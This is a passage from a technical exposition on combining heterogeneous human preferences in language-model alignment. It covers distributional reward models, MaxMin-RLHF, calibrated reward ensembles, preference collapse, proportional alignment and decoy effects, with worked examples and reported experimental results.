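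where $D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two people give different answers and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one person gives different answers on two occasions. In the three-group example, two randomly chosen people disagree about A and B 45.5% of the time, but nobody changes their own answer, so $\tau$ is 0.91. If the same 65 to 35 split came from identical people who wavered, both chances would be 45.5% and $\tau$ would be zero. Repeated questions can't separate wavering from indifference, but an option to abstain can.

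The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from their lasting preference. An unsure person who remembers their first answer and repeats it would appear to have a firm opinion. A person can also misread the instructions the same way every time, so lasting disagreement may still come from error. To classify a single comparison with 95% confidence when the relevant quantities are at least 0.1 from their thresholds, Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee requires about 61,000 single labels, 15,000 repeated pairs and 1,000 labels with an option to abstain. Far less data was enough in their simulations, but they haven't tested the method on real annotators.

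### A range of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that standard reward learning averages over hidden context, such as who is judging a response or by what criterion, according to Borda's rule. They also proposed distributional preference learning to detect hidden context. In this method, the reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response. The spread of the distribution is meant to show how the score changes with the hidden context, and more data does not necessarily narrow it.

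In the mean-and-variance version, each response has a normal distribution with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$. The predicted preference probability is the chance that a score drawn for $y$ exceeds one drawn for $y'$:

$$P(y \succ y') = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is Thurstone's model from 1927 with a separate spread for each response. In the categorical version, the model gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so the distribution can have any shape, including two separate peaks. Both versions learn by maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices.

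Comparisons reveal the spread in a response's scores because a disputed response loses to weak rivals and beats strong ones more often than a less disputed response with the same average. Suppose a response has one rival whose average is a point higher and another whose average is a point lower, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the response's own standard deviation is also 0.5, it beats the weaker rival 92% of the time and the stronger one 8% of the time. If its standard deviation is 2, it beats them 69% and 31% of the time. But random mistakes also pull results toward 50%, so a wide distribution may come from error as well as disagreement.

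For a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the effect as

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]}.$$

This is the share of the variation in scores that the text of the responses explains. Hidden context accounts for the rest.

A 2023 test of the method used a dataset published by Anthropic, in which some labelers chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. When all the labels are combined, the reward model is not given the criterion behind each one. In the mean-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone, but only 0.53 for the combination. The categorical version showed the same pattern, with values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

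A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot. Many jailbreaks work by making the goal of being helpful conflict with the goal of being harmless, so Siththaranjan and colleagues checked how often each reward model scored a jailbroken reply above a safe one. They also measured how well each model predicted which response to a harmless prompt people chose as more helpful.

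| Reward model | Labels | Prefers jailbroken reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, using the 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
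| Categorical, using the 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The 1% quantile is the score that a response is predicted to exceed in 99% of contexts. A jailbroken reply scores well for helpfulness but badly for harmlessness, so its 1% quantile is low. Learning the distribution did not reduce the jailbreak rate by itself. With the mean as the score, both distributional models did worse than the standard one, and the improvement came only from using the low quantile. (The experiment tested reward models, not chatbots trained on them.)

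Training a policy requires a single number to maximise, so a developer has to choose a rule for turning the distribution into that number. The three-group example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose each person gives 2 points to their favourite response, 1 to the next and 0 to the last.

| Response | Scores 2 | Scores 1 | Scores 0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25% | 35% | 1.05 |
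| B | 35% | 40% | 25% | 1.10 |
| C | 25% | 35% | 40% | 0.85 |

Maximising the mean or the 30% quantile leads to B, while maximising the chance of a top score leads to A. At the 1% quantile all three responses score zero, so a KL penalty keeps the policy at the reference policy. Maximising that quantile lets any group slightly larger than 1% of the population veto a response, which may be sensible for dangerous instructions but would be a poor way to choose between writing styles.

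These distributions also leave out who holds which opinion. If we draw the scores for two responses independently from the table and split ties evenly, A beats B 49% of the time, B beats C 59% and C beats A 44%. The true figures are 65%, 75% and 60%. The predictions are almost identical to those of the Bradley-Terry fit, because independent draws ignore that the same person judges both responses. The mean-and-variance version can't represent any cycle, since it always favours the response with the higher mean.

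### Putting the worst-off group first

To keep track of who wants what, a developer can fit a separate reward to each group. If nobody has recorded the groups, an expectation-maximisation algorithm can look for them. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with several rough reward models and repeat two steps:

1. Assign each person to the reward model that makes all their recorded choices most probable.
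2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the people assigned to it.

This needs an identifier for each person and usually several choices from each. In the three-group example, someone who prefers A to B could belong to the first group or the third. If they also compare B with C, their two answers identify the group. The developer also has to set the number of groups in advance.

Separate rewards don't settle what a shared model should do. Chakraborty and colleagues adopt an egalitarian rule and maximise the average reward of whichever group is worst off:

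$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward of group $u$. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and trains the policy on that group's reward. The average runs over all prompts, so a group can do badly on one prompt if it does well on others.

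With 2, 1 and 0 points for each person's first, second and third choices, a policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$ earns the three groups

$$2a+b, \qquad 2b+c, \qquad 2c+a.$$

These sum to 3, so the worst-off group can't get more than 1. It gets exactly 1 only if all three groups do, which requires $a = b = c = 1/3$. The calculation doesn't use the groups' sizes. If the first group were 98% of the population, Nash learning without a penalty would always answer A, but MaxMin would still give each response a third of the time. MaxMin therefore protects a small group with a serious need, such as the students in the earlier example who depend on the Pell Grant, but it gives the same protection to a small group that wants something harmful.

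The result also depends on how the developer compares scores between groups. Suppose we add 1 to all of the first group's scores. The scores fit the data equally well, because only the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores matter. But that group now looks better off, and the MaxMin policy gives B a third of the time, C two-thirds of the time and never A, the group's favourite. Rescaling one group's scores would change the policy too. A developer has to fix a common scale before asking which group is worst off, and comparisons within each group can't supply one.

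Chakraborty and colleagues first tried the method with GPT-2 on film reviews. They simulated a population in which 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the MaxMin model wrote reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences were compatible, unlike the rankings in the three-group example.

A larger test used Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. The expectation-maximisation algorithm sorted 60 simulated users into the correct two groups within four rounds. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was 10 times larger, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

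The next table gives the finished model's win rate against the original Tulu 2 for whichever group was served worse. GPT-4 judged the answers.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5% | 53.7% | 46.0% |
| P3 | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The expectation-maximisation step used data with equal numbers from each group, so the middle column is the fairest comparison. MaxMin is ahead by 0.8 to 5.5 percentage points, but the test had only 50 prompts, which gives each figure a margin of error of about 14 points.

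If a dataset records annotators' characteristics, the developer doesn't have to infer groups. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, make the reward depend on the person as well as the response:

$$r(u,x,y) = u^{\top}\,\Theta\,\phi(x,y).$$

Here $u$ lists characteristics such as age and education, $\phi$ lists features of the prompt and response, and the matrix $\Theta$ sets how much each characteristic changes the value of each feature. Assuming that a few underlying factors account for most of $\Theta$ reduces the number of values to estimate. With 20 characteristics, 4,096 features and three factors, that number falls from about 82,000 to about 12,000.

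A model trained this way can answer a child's question about stars more simply than an adult's, so it doesn't need a rule for combining their preferences. If it could recognise the groups in the three-group example, everyone would get their first choice. However, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues point out that people with the same recorded characteristics often disagree. A chatbot may also know very little about the person using it.

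### An ensemble that votes like the annotators

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues use neither identities nor predefined groups. They train an ensemble, a set of reward models with weights that sum to 1. For any two responses, each member votes for the one it scores higher. Write $\hat P(y \succ y')$ for the total weight of the members that vote for $y$. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated to within $\varepsilon$ if

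$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat P(y \succ y') - P(y \succ y')\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the average runs over prompts and pairs of responses from the reference policy. If 70% of people prefer one response, members with about 70% of the weight should prefer it too. In the three-group example, three members with the groups' rankings and weights of 40%, 35% and 25% match every percentage exactly.

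The main theorem is that the number of members needed is at most on the order of $1/\varepsilon$, however many people there are. To see why, suppose we choose $k$ people at random and make each person's true reward function a member, with equal weights. For a pair with preference probability $P$, the expected squared error is $P(1-P)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 members, the expected average error is at most 0.01, so at least one choice of 25 people must have an average error no higher than that.

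Developers can't build this ensemble directly, because they never observe anyone's full reward function. Even for a single prompt with every preference probability known, finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues therefore add members one at a time. They train one reward model to match the recorded vote shares, train the next on the remaining error, and readjust all the weights after each addition. This requires several labels for each pair, and the vote shares are imprecise when there are few. If people are evenly divided and four of them label a pair, the recorded share is typically off by 25 percentage points.

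They trained ensembles of eight models built on Llama 3 8B, using the three human datasets and PersonalLLM, whose preferences come from other reward models. They compared each ensemble with an ideal single model that always picks the majority's choice. Two to four members were enough to achieve a lower squared error than this ideal model on new prompts, and the gains levelled off at around six.

The ideal model is easy to beat because it must predict 0% or 100% for every pair. Always predicting 50% gives a smaller squared error whenever the average majority share is below 75%, as it is in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Two opposed models with equal weights would predict 50% for every pair without learning anything about the prompts. Beating the ideal model is therefore stronger evidence on the Reddit summaries, where the average majority share is 84%. The members ranked sample responses differently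 from one another, but the researchers didn't check whether any member matched the views of an actual group.

A calibrated ensemble could include a member with extreme views that happens to balance another member's errors. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that a developer can remove members that disagree with the population far more than necessary, with a limited loss of calibration. However, the limit is loose, and the ensemble's error could rise from 0.01 to about 0.12.

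The plan is to train a separate policy on each reward model, although the experiments don't include this step. A developer could then show users an answer from every policy, pick the policy that suits each user, or choose one at random according to the weights. In the three-group example without a KL penalty, random choice gives A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%. Combining the answers into one would require another rule.

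### What a second comparison reveals

An ensemble can match every preference probability and still describe the population incorrectly. The next table shows three populations that split 50-50 on every pair of responses. The last two columns use additional information, either two choices by the same person or a person's favourite among all three responses.

| Population | Each pair | Same person picks A over B and B over C | Favourite of three: A, B, C |
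|---|---|---|---|
| Half rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A | 50% | 50% | 50%, 0%, 50% |
| Half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B | 50% | 0% | 0%, 50%, 50% |
| Nobody has a preference, so all choose at random | 50% | 25% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

No amount of anonymous data with one comparison per person can distinguish these populations, even though B is everyone's second choice in one and the favourite of half the people in another. A developer who wanted to avoid giving anyone their last choice would answer B for the population in the top row and A for the one below it. For the third population, the choice of answer would not matter.

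If we assume that everyone has a fixed ranking, percentages from single comparisons are sometimes enough to recover the mix of rankings. In the three-group example, the percentages reach the limit set by the triangle inequality, and only the original mix of 40%, 35% and 25% produces them. But we can't confirm from the percentages that people's rankings are fixed.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove a general version of this result. They represent each response by a list of features $\phi(y)$ and each person by a list of weights $\theta$ of length 1, and assume that the person's utility is $\theta \cdot \phi(y)$. A comparison depends only on the difference $q = \phi(y) - \phi(y')$, and the person picks $y$ when $\theta \cdot q$ is positive. Suppose we ask about directions $q$ chosen evenly from all around the sphere, and average $q$ while counting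 it as zero whenever the person rejects $y$. The directions a person accepts fill the half of the sphere centred on $\theta$, so the average points along $\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathbf{1}\{\theta \cdot q \ge 0\}\,q\big] = c\,\theta,$$

where $c$ is a known positive constant. Averaging over many people, each of whom answers one question, gives the population's average $\theta$. If half the people want long answers and the other half want equally short ones, their weights are exact opposites and the average is zero. A population split over formality gives zero as well.

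Now suppose each person answers two questions, $q_1$ and $q_2$. Averaging the products of their features in the same way gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\theta\cdot q_1 \ge 0,\;\theta\cdot q_2 \ge 0\}\,q_1 q_2^{\top}\big] = c^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\theta\theta^{\top}\big].$$

The product $\theta\theta^{\top}$ is the same for $\theta$ and $-\theta$, so opposite preferences no longer cancel when it is averaged over people, and the average shows whether people are divided over length or formality. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of $\theta$. Single comparisons already determine the average of every product of an odd number of weights, and pairs of answers from one person determine the averages of the even products.

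One graded comparison per person can also be enough to learn what different groups want. If people report only strong preferences, half of a population evenly split over length will say they strongly prefer the long answer, while people who don't care about length will report nothing. The proof works for almost any definition of "strong", but the developer must control both the size and the direction of the difference between two responses.

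The theorems require demanding conditions. The features must capture everything people care about, utility must be linear in them, and the developer must be able to produce a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. The theorems also assume unlimited data, and learning the whole distribution takes more people than learning the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that without such structure, no method can always recover even the ranking of responses by average utility from anonymous comparisons, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Ge and colleagues avoid this impossibility partly by giving every $\theta$ the same length, which rules out a population where some people care much more than others.

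Other researchers recommend asking annotators about three responses at once. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that comparisons of two responses are not enough to learn about hidden types of annotator. It also extends DPO with an expectation-maximisation procedure that infers the types and trains a policy for each. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) studies whether people who like one response also tend to like another. Pairwise choices can't reveal this correlation, but the paper proves that choices of the best of three can do so under its model.

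Some developers already collect data showing which choices came from the same person, then discard that information. Each ranking by an InstructGPT labeler, for example, contains many choices by that person, but once developers split the rankings into anonymous pairs, nobody can tell which choices belong together. Keeping the rankings whole, or storing an identifier with each pair, would preserve that link without extra labeling. This would help developers estimate what groups exist, but they would still need some information about each new user of a deployed model to identify that user's group.

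## Can a policy reproduce the spread of opinion in a population?

Even without information about which group a user belongs to, a chatbot can vary its answers so that each appears about as often as people favour it. Researchers have pursued two versions of this goal. Preference matching gives each response the probability assigned by a choice model of the population, while population-proportional alignment gives it a probability close to the share of people who like it best.

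The two goals coincide if people choose by Luce's rule, because a response's share of the total strength is then also the chance that a randomly chosen person likes it best. Otherwise the goals can differ. In the three-group example, the first-choice shares for A, B and C are 40%, 35% and 25%, but preference matching gives about 35%, 38% and 27%.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which training almost entirely removes a minority's preference. Suppose 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another. Even with an accurate Bradley-Terry reward, a policy trained only to maximise reward always gives the first. With a KL penalty and a reference policy that gives the two equal probability, the trained policy gives the first response 60%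 of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.01$.

Setting $\beta = 1$ would reproduce the 51 to 49 split, but only because this reference policy is even. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the trained policy at $\beta = 1$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\times\frac{P(y \succ y')}{P(y' \succ y)}.$$

Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, but the reference policy recommends oranges 99 times as often as apples. After training, the model recommends apples only 2.3% of the time. Better preference data wouldn't help, since the reward in this example is already perfect. Stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL divergence with a related measure doesn't remove it either.

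One experiment measured how uneven real reference policies are by generating two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and comparing the probabilities the model gave them. One response was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. Length may explain this, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words) and so shrinks roughly exponentially as the text gets longer. But the chance that a chatbot recommends apples is a sum over every possible wording of that advice, so extreme odds between two texts don't show that the odds between two opinions are extreme.

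### An entropy term with a fixed weight

The proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with the negative logarithm of the policy's own probability:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy, which grows as the policy spreads its probability more evenly. Let $\pi^*(y) = e^{r(y)}/Z$ be the softmax of the reward, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Then $r = \log\pi^* + \log Z$, and the objective becomes

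$$\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

This is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The entropy term must have a weight of 1, because a weight of $\tau$ would give the softmax of $r/\tau$. At $\tau = 0.1$, for example, the 51 to 49 split would again become 60 to 40. Other reinforcement learning methods also reward entropy, but they tune its weight for performance.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that essentially no other penalty of this kind works. Suppose the objective adds some function $R(\pi(y))$ to the reward. At the optimum, $r(y)$ plus the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$ must be the same for every response. If the optimum is the softmax, $r(y)$ equals $\log\pi(y)$ plus a constant, so

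$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\log\pi + \text{constant}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad R(\pi) = -\log\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The last two terms have the same average whatever the policy is, so only the entropy matters.

The method changes the policy objective but keeps the Bradley-Terry reward. It depends on that reward more than reward maximisation does, because it uses the size of every gap between responses rather than only which response scores highest. In the three-group example, the policy matches a fitted model that is wrong about all three pairs. Near-duplicate responses also distort the policy. If developers add a paraphrase of B that everyone values as much as B, sample all four responses equally often and refit the reward, the probability of giving B in either version rises from 38% to 54%.

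In practice, the plain entropy term can also lead the policy to put a lot of probability on gibberish, because almost all possible strings of tokens are gibberish and the reward model never learned to score them. When Xiao and colleagues trained the small model OPT-1.3B with this term, its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each next token is, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. They therefore use the entropy term only for responses to which the reference policy assigns enough probability, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. In theory, the policy then matches the reward model's preferences among the plausible responses.

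The mismatch here is the KL divergence between the policy's relative preference for two responses and the reward model's. On Llama-2-7B, the new method with the theoretically correct weight reduced it from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57. That is still a poor match, equal to the score of a policy that always gave a response that the reward model predicted only 21% of people would prefer. A policy that treated the two responses as equally likely would score only 0.51, even when the reward model predicted a 90 to 10 split. The new method also more than doubled the average length of the responses.

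### Can a game produce the same policy?

Nash learning doesn't achieve preference matching even when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Under that model, unless scores tie, one response is a Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff that is a smooth function of the pairwise preferences makes the preference-matching policy the only equilibrium.

Under Bradley-Terry, the preference probability for two responses depends only on the ratio of their probabilities under the target policy $\pi^*$. The theorem therefore assumes that the payoff for response $i$ against a different response $j$ is $f(\pi^*_i/\pi^*_j)$, where $f$ is smooth, and that the payoff for any response against itself is a constant $C$. Neither $f$ nor $C$ may depend on $n$, the number of possible responses.

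For $\pi^*$ to be the only equilibrium, it must earn the same payoff $t$ against every response, since otherwise it could change slightly and remain an equilibrium. So for every $j$,

$$C\pi^*_j + \sum_{i\ne j}\pi^*_i\, f\!\Big(\frac{\pi^*_i}{\pi^*_j}\Big) = t.$$

This has to hold for every possible target. Compare the equations for two responses, and consider a new target that moves a little probability between two others. Both equations must change by the same amount, which forces $f(x) = C_3 + C_2/x$ for some constants $C_2$ and $C_3$. Substituting this back in shows that the payoffs are equal only if

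$$C_3 = C + (n-1)\,C_2.$$

The payoff therefore depends on $n$, which the theorem rules out. The only exception is $C_2 = 0$, which makes all payoffs equal and every policy an equilibrium. A suitable payoff exists if developers know $n$, but for a language model $n$ is enormous and in practice unknown.

The theorem covers games with no penalty or bonus outside the payoff. Shi and colleagues leave games with such terms for future work, but one case follows easily from the entropy result. Suppose the payoff is the log-odds of preference and each player gets an entropy bonus with a weight of 1. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds are a difference in rewards, so each player separately maximises its average reward plus its entropy, and both arrive at the softmax. A smooth payoff alone can't produce the match. It remains unclear what a policy should match when preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry.

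### Matching the share of first choices

One possible target that doesn't require Bradley-Terry is the share of people who like each response best. Nash learning can miss this badly:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who like it best | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Preference matching | 35% | 38% | 27% |
| Nash learning, no penalty | 50% | 20% | 30% |

B has more supporters than C but gets a lower probability, because its probability depends on the margin between the other two responses. If the second and third groups swapped sizes, only 25% of people would favour B most, but its probability would still be 20%.

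Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, set out four requirements, or axioms, for a method that respects these shares:

- **Monotonicity:** moving a response up in someone's ranking can't reduce its probability.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets at least as much probability.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** each response gets at least some positive fraction, $\alpha$, of its share of first choices. The fraction may vary between populations, and $\alpha = 1$ is a perfect match.
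- **Population-bounded manipulability:** a group that lies about its preferences can't push its favourite above a limit that depends on the group's size, and that limit is below 100% unless the group is the whole population.

Choosing a person at random and giving their favourite response satisfies all four. Voting theorists call this rule random dictatorship, and drawing one member of a perfectly calibrated reward ensemble is equivalent to it in the three-group example. But pairwise percentages don't always determine how many people favour each response. Suppose one population has three equal groups with the rankings A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B. In another, two-thirds of people rank the responses A, B, C and one-third rank them C, B, A. In both populations, two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer A to C and two-thirds prefer B to C. Yet B is the favourite of a third of the first population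 and of nobody in the second.

The percentages do set an upper limit on each share. People who like a response best choose it in every comparison, so their share of the population can't exceed its lowest preference probability:

$$u_i = \min_{j\ne i} P(y_i \succ y_j).$$

Kim and colleagues give each response a probability proportional to this limit, $\pi(y_i) = u_i/\sum_j u_j$. In the three-group example, A does worst against C, with 40%; B does worst against A, with 35%; and C does worst against B, with 25%. No true share can exceed its limit, and both the shares and the limits sum to 100%, so each share must equal its limit and the policy matches the first choices exactly. For the two populations with identical percentages, the limits are 67%, 33% and 33%, so the policy assigns probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%.

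The policy is guaranteed to give every response at least $1/\sum_j u_j$ of its true share. Developers can calculate this fraction from the comparisons, and it is 75% in the two-population example. The guarantee can be much weaker when there are many responses. If people split evenly on every pair, the method treats all $n$ responses equally, even if one is the favourite of half the population. That response then gets only $2/n$ of its share, and no method that uses only pairwise percentages can guarantee more for every population. Paraphrases are a problem for this method too. If people are evenly split between B and a copy of it, each version still has a limit of 35%, so their combined probability rises to 52%.

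The method does better on manipulation. If everyone else is honest, a group with population share $w$ can't raise its favourite above

$$\frac{u}{u + 1 - w},$$

where $u$ is the limit for its favourite. In the three-group example $u = w$, so no group can push its favourite above its true share. Under Nash learning, by contrast, a quarter of the first group could raise A from 50% to 62.5% by pretending to prefer B to A.

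This notion of proportionality depends only on people's favourite responses. It also conflicts with always choosing a Condorcet winner, since a response that 49% of people prefer must get some probability. Kim and colleagues therefore offer a compromise that multiplies each $u_i$ by $e^{\kappa u_i}$ before rescaling. A larger $\kappa$ favours responses with a high $u_i$. As $\kappa$ approaches infinity, the policy converges to always giving the response whose worst defeat is narrowest, as the leader does in Stackelberg learning without penalties.

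### Testing proportional alignment

The next table covers experiments on film recommendations and three language-model tasks. A representation score of 0.5 means that the worst-represented option or group got half its share. The baseline for films was standard RLHF without a penalty, and the baseline for the other tasks was DPO. Win rates are against a randomly chosen film or the original language model.

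| Task | Proportional: win rate | Proportional: representation | Baseline: win rate | Baseline: representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 59.9% | 0.49 | 77.8% | 0 |
| Favourite colours | 61.6% | 0.09 | 85.7% | 0 |
| Level of expertise | 76.1% | 0.14 | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Friendly or unfriendly style | 84.0% | 0.50 | 84.8% | 0.38 |

The film test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Nash learning also had a representation score of zero. The upper limits on the films' shares averaged 18.9%, while the true shares of 20 films must average 5%. The limits alone guaranteed the proportional method a score of only about 0.26, and it scored higher. When a group lied, its favourite film gained an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning, but less than 0.1 under the proportional method with $\kappa = 1$.

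The language-model results are weaker. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on preferences from simulated people for the colour questions and from GPT-4.1 for the expertise and style tasks. One colour got only 9% of its share. The expertise and style tasks each had two groups, making up 80% and 20% of the simulated population. With only two options, the pairwise percentages give the shares exactly, so the low scores on these tasks must come from errors in learning or measurement. GPT-4.1 also classified the trained model's answers, which added noise.

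Using two broad groups avoids a difficulty with free text. People who want a friendly answer may still prefer different wordings, so each exact text could be the favourite of almost nobody. A developer therefore has to decide which responses express the same opinion before asking whether a model represents opinions in proportion.

### Learning from approved and rejected responses

Density-ratio methods learn the distribution of responses that people label as preferred, without modelling how people choose. They need only a set of preferred responses and a set of rejected ones, which don't have to be paired. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) improves on direct density ratio optimisation (DDRO), a 2025 method by Higuchi and Suzuki.

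Both methods assume that the reference policy is a mixture of the preferred distribution, $p^+$, and the rejected one, $p^-$:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = \alpha\,p^+ + (1-\alpha)\,p^-.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the reference policy's responses that people would label as preferred. DDRO estimates the ratio $p^-/p^+$, which becomes infinite for a response that appears only among the rejected ones. That makes training unstable, and the adjustment that stabilises it also invalidates the proof that it converges to $p^+$. Takahashi and colleagues instead estimate $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which can never exceed $1/\alpha$. With $T = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $\varphi(t) = \log(1+e^t)$, they minimise

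$$\mathbb{E}_{p^+}\big[(1+\alpha)\varphi(T) - T\big] + \mathbb{E}_{p^-}\big[(1-\alpha)\varphi(T)\big].$$

The minimum is at $\pi = p^+$. If the mixture assumption holds and the model can represent $p^+$, the policy converges to it as the data grow, even when preferences are cyclic.

It is less clear that $p^+$ is a good target. By Bayes' rule,

$$p^+(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y)}{\alpha},$$

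where $q(y)$ is the chance that people label $y$ as preferred. If the labels come from comparing two different responses, drawn evenly in the three-group example, the target is 35%, 37% and 28%. These probabilities are proportional to average win rates, not to shares of first choices, and they still depend on how often the reference policy produces each response. When half of all labels are positive, the target can at most double any response's probability. A correct answer that the reference policy gives 20% of the time would appear no more than 40% of the time, even if everyone preferred it to every alternative.

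The new method was at least as good as DDRO on one dataset and about equal to it on another. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, its length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo were 17.3% and 17.1%, compared with 15.7% and 17.3% for DDRO. Win rates measure answer quality, so these results don't show how closely the answers match the spread of opinion. The training responses came from public datasets rather than the models being trained, so the mixture assumption probably didn't hold exactly.

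### Matters of taste and questions of fact

Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only where there is no single correct answer. If 90% of people prefer a correct statement about a drug's dose and 10% prefer a wrong one, a matching policy gives the wrong dose 10% of the time, while Nash learning without a penalty would always give the correct one. The minority's preference here is a mistake, and reproducing it harms everyone, including the minority.

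The case for matching is stronger when a model suggests names for a character or represents a population. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain cares whether customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a model that always names the more popular dish hides these proportions. An individual asking for a recommendation has less to gain from matching. In the three-group example, drawing answers in proportion to first choices gives the average person their favourite 34.5% of the time, while always answering A does so 40% of the time.

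A 70 to 30 split could come from different tastes or from a common misconception. The percentages alone don't show which, so developers would have to classify prompts in some other way. For the restaurant chain, the model could also state the split in words. One answer saying that about 70% of customers prefer one dish is more useful than ten answers, seven of which name it.

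## What if a preference depends on how the choice is presented?

All the objectives so far treat each choice between responses as a fact about those responses. But people may choose differently when they see a third response, compare a result with what they expected, or are asked the question in different words. Some researchers build such effects into their model of the chooser, while others doubt that a settled preference always exists.

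### When a third option changes the odds between two

Luce's rule assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer. If $P(x \mid S)$ is the chance of picking $x$ from a set $S$, then for any two sets $S$ and $T$ that both contain $x$ and $y$,

$$\frac{P(x \mid S)}{P(y \mid S)} = \frac{P(x \mid T)}{P(y \mid T)}.$$

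Arrow's independence condition, which applies to voting rules, often goes by the same name.

The three-group example violates IIA even though nobody's preferences change. If people can choose only A or C, 40% pick A and 60% pick C. If B is also available, the second group switches from C to B, and the shares for A, B and C become 40%, 35% and 25%. The odds of A against C rise from 2:3 to 8:5. Adding a near-duplicate of one option has a similar effect, because the duplicate takes most of its support from the option it resembles.

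*Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson and Benson, 2020) describes a stranger case, the decoy effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. Suppose people divide evenly between a short answer and a detailed one. We then add a decoy that is as long as the detailed answer but leaves out an important step. The shares below are invented to show the pattern.

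| Options shown | Short | Detailed | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 50% | – |
| Three, under Luce's rule | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Three, with a decoy effect | 38% | 60% | 2% |

No mixture of people with fixed rankings can produce the last row. Anyone who picks the detailed answer from all three ranks it above the short one, so they would also have picked it from the original two. When rankings are fixed, adding an option can therefore never raise another option's share.

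A decoy can determine which answer a model gives even if almost nobody picks the decoy. If a developer fits Luce's rule to the last row, the detailed answer scores 0.46 higher than the short one. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and an even reference policy, the trained model gives the detailed answer about 96 times as often as the short one, even though people who see only those two answers choose each equally often.

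### Modelling the push and pull of other options

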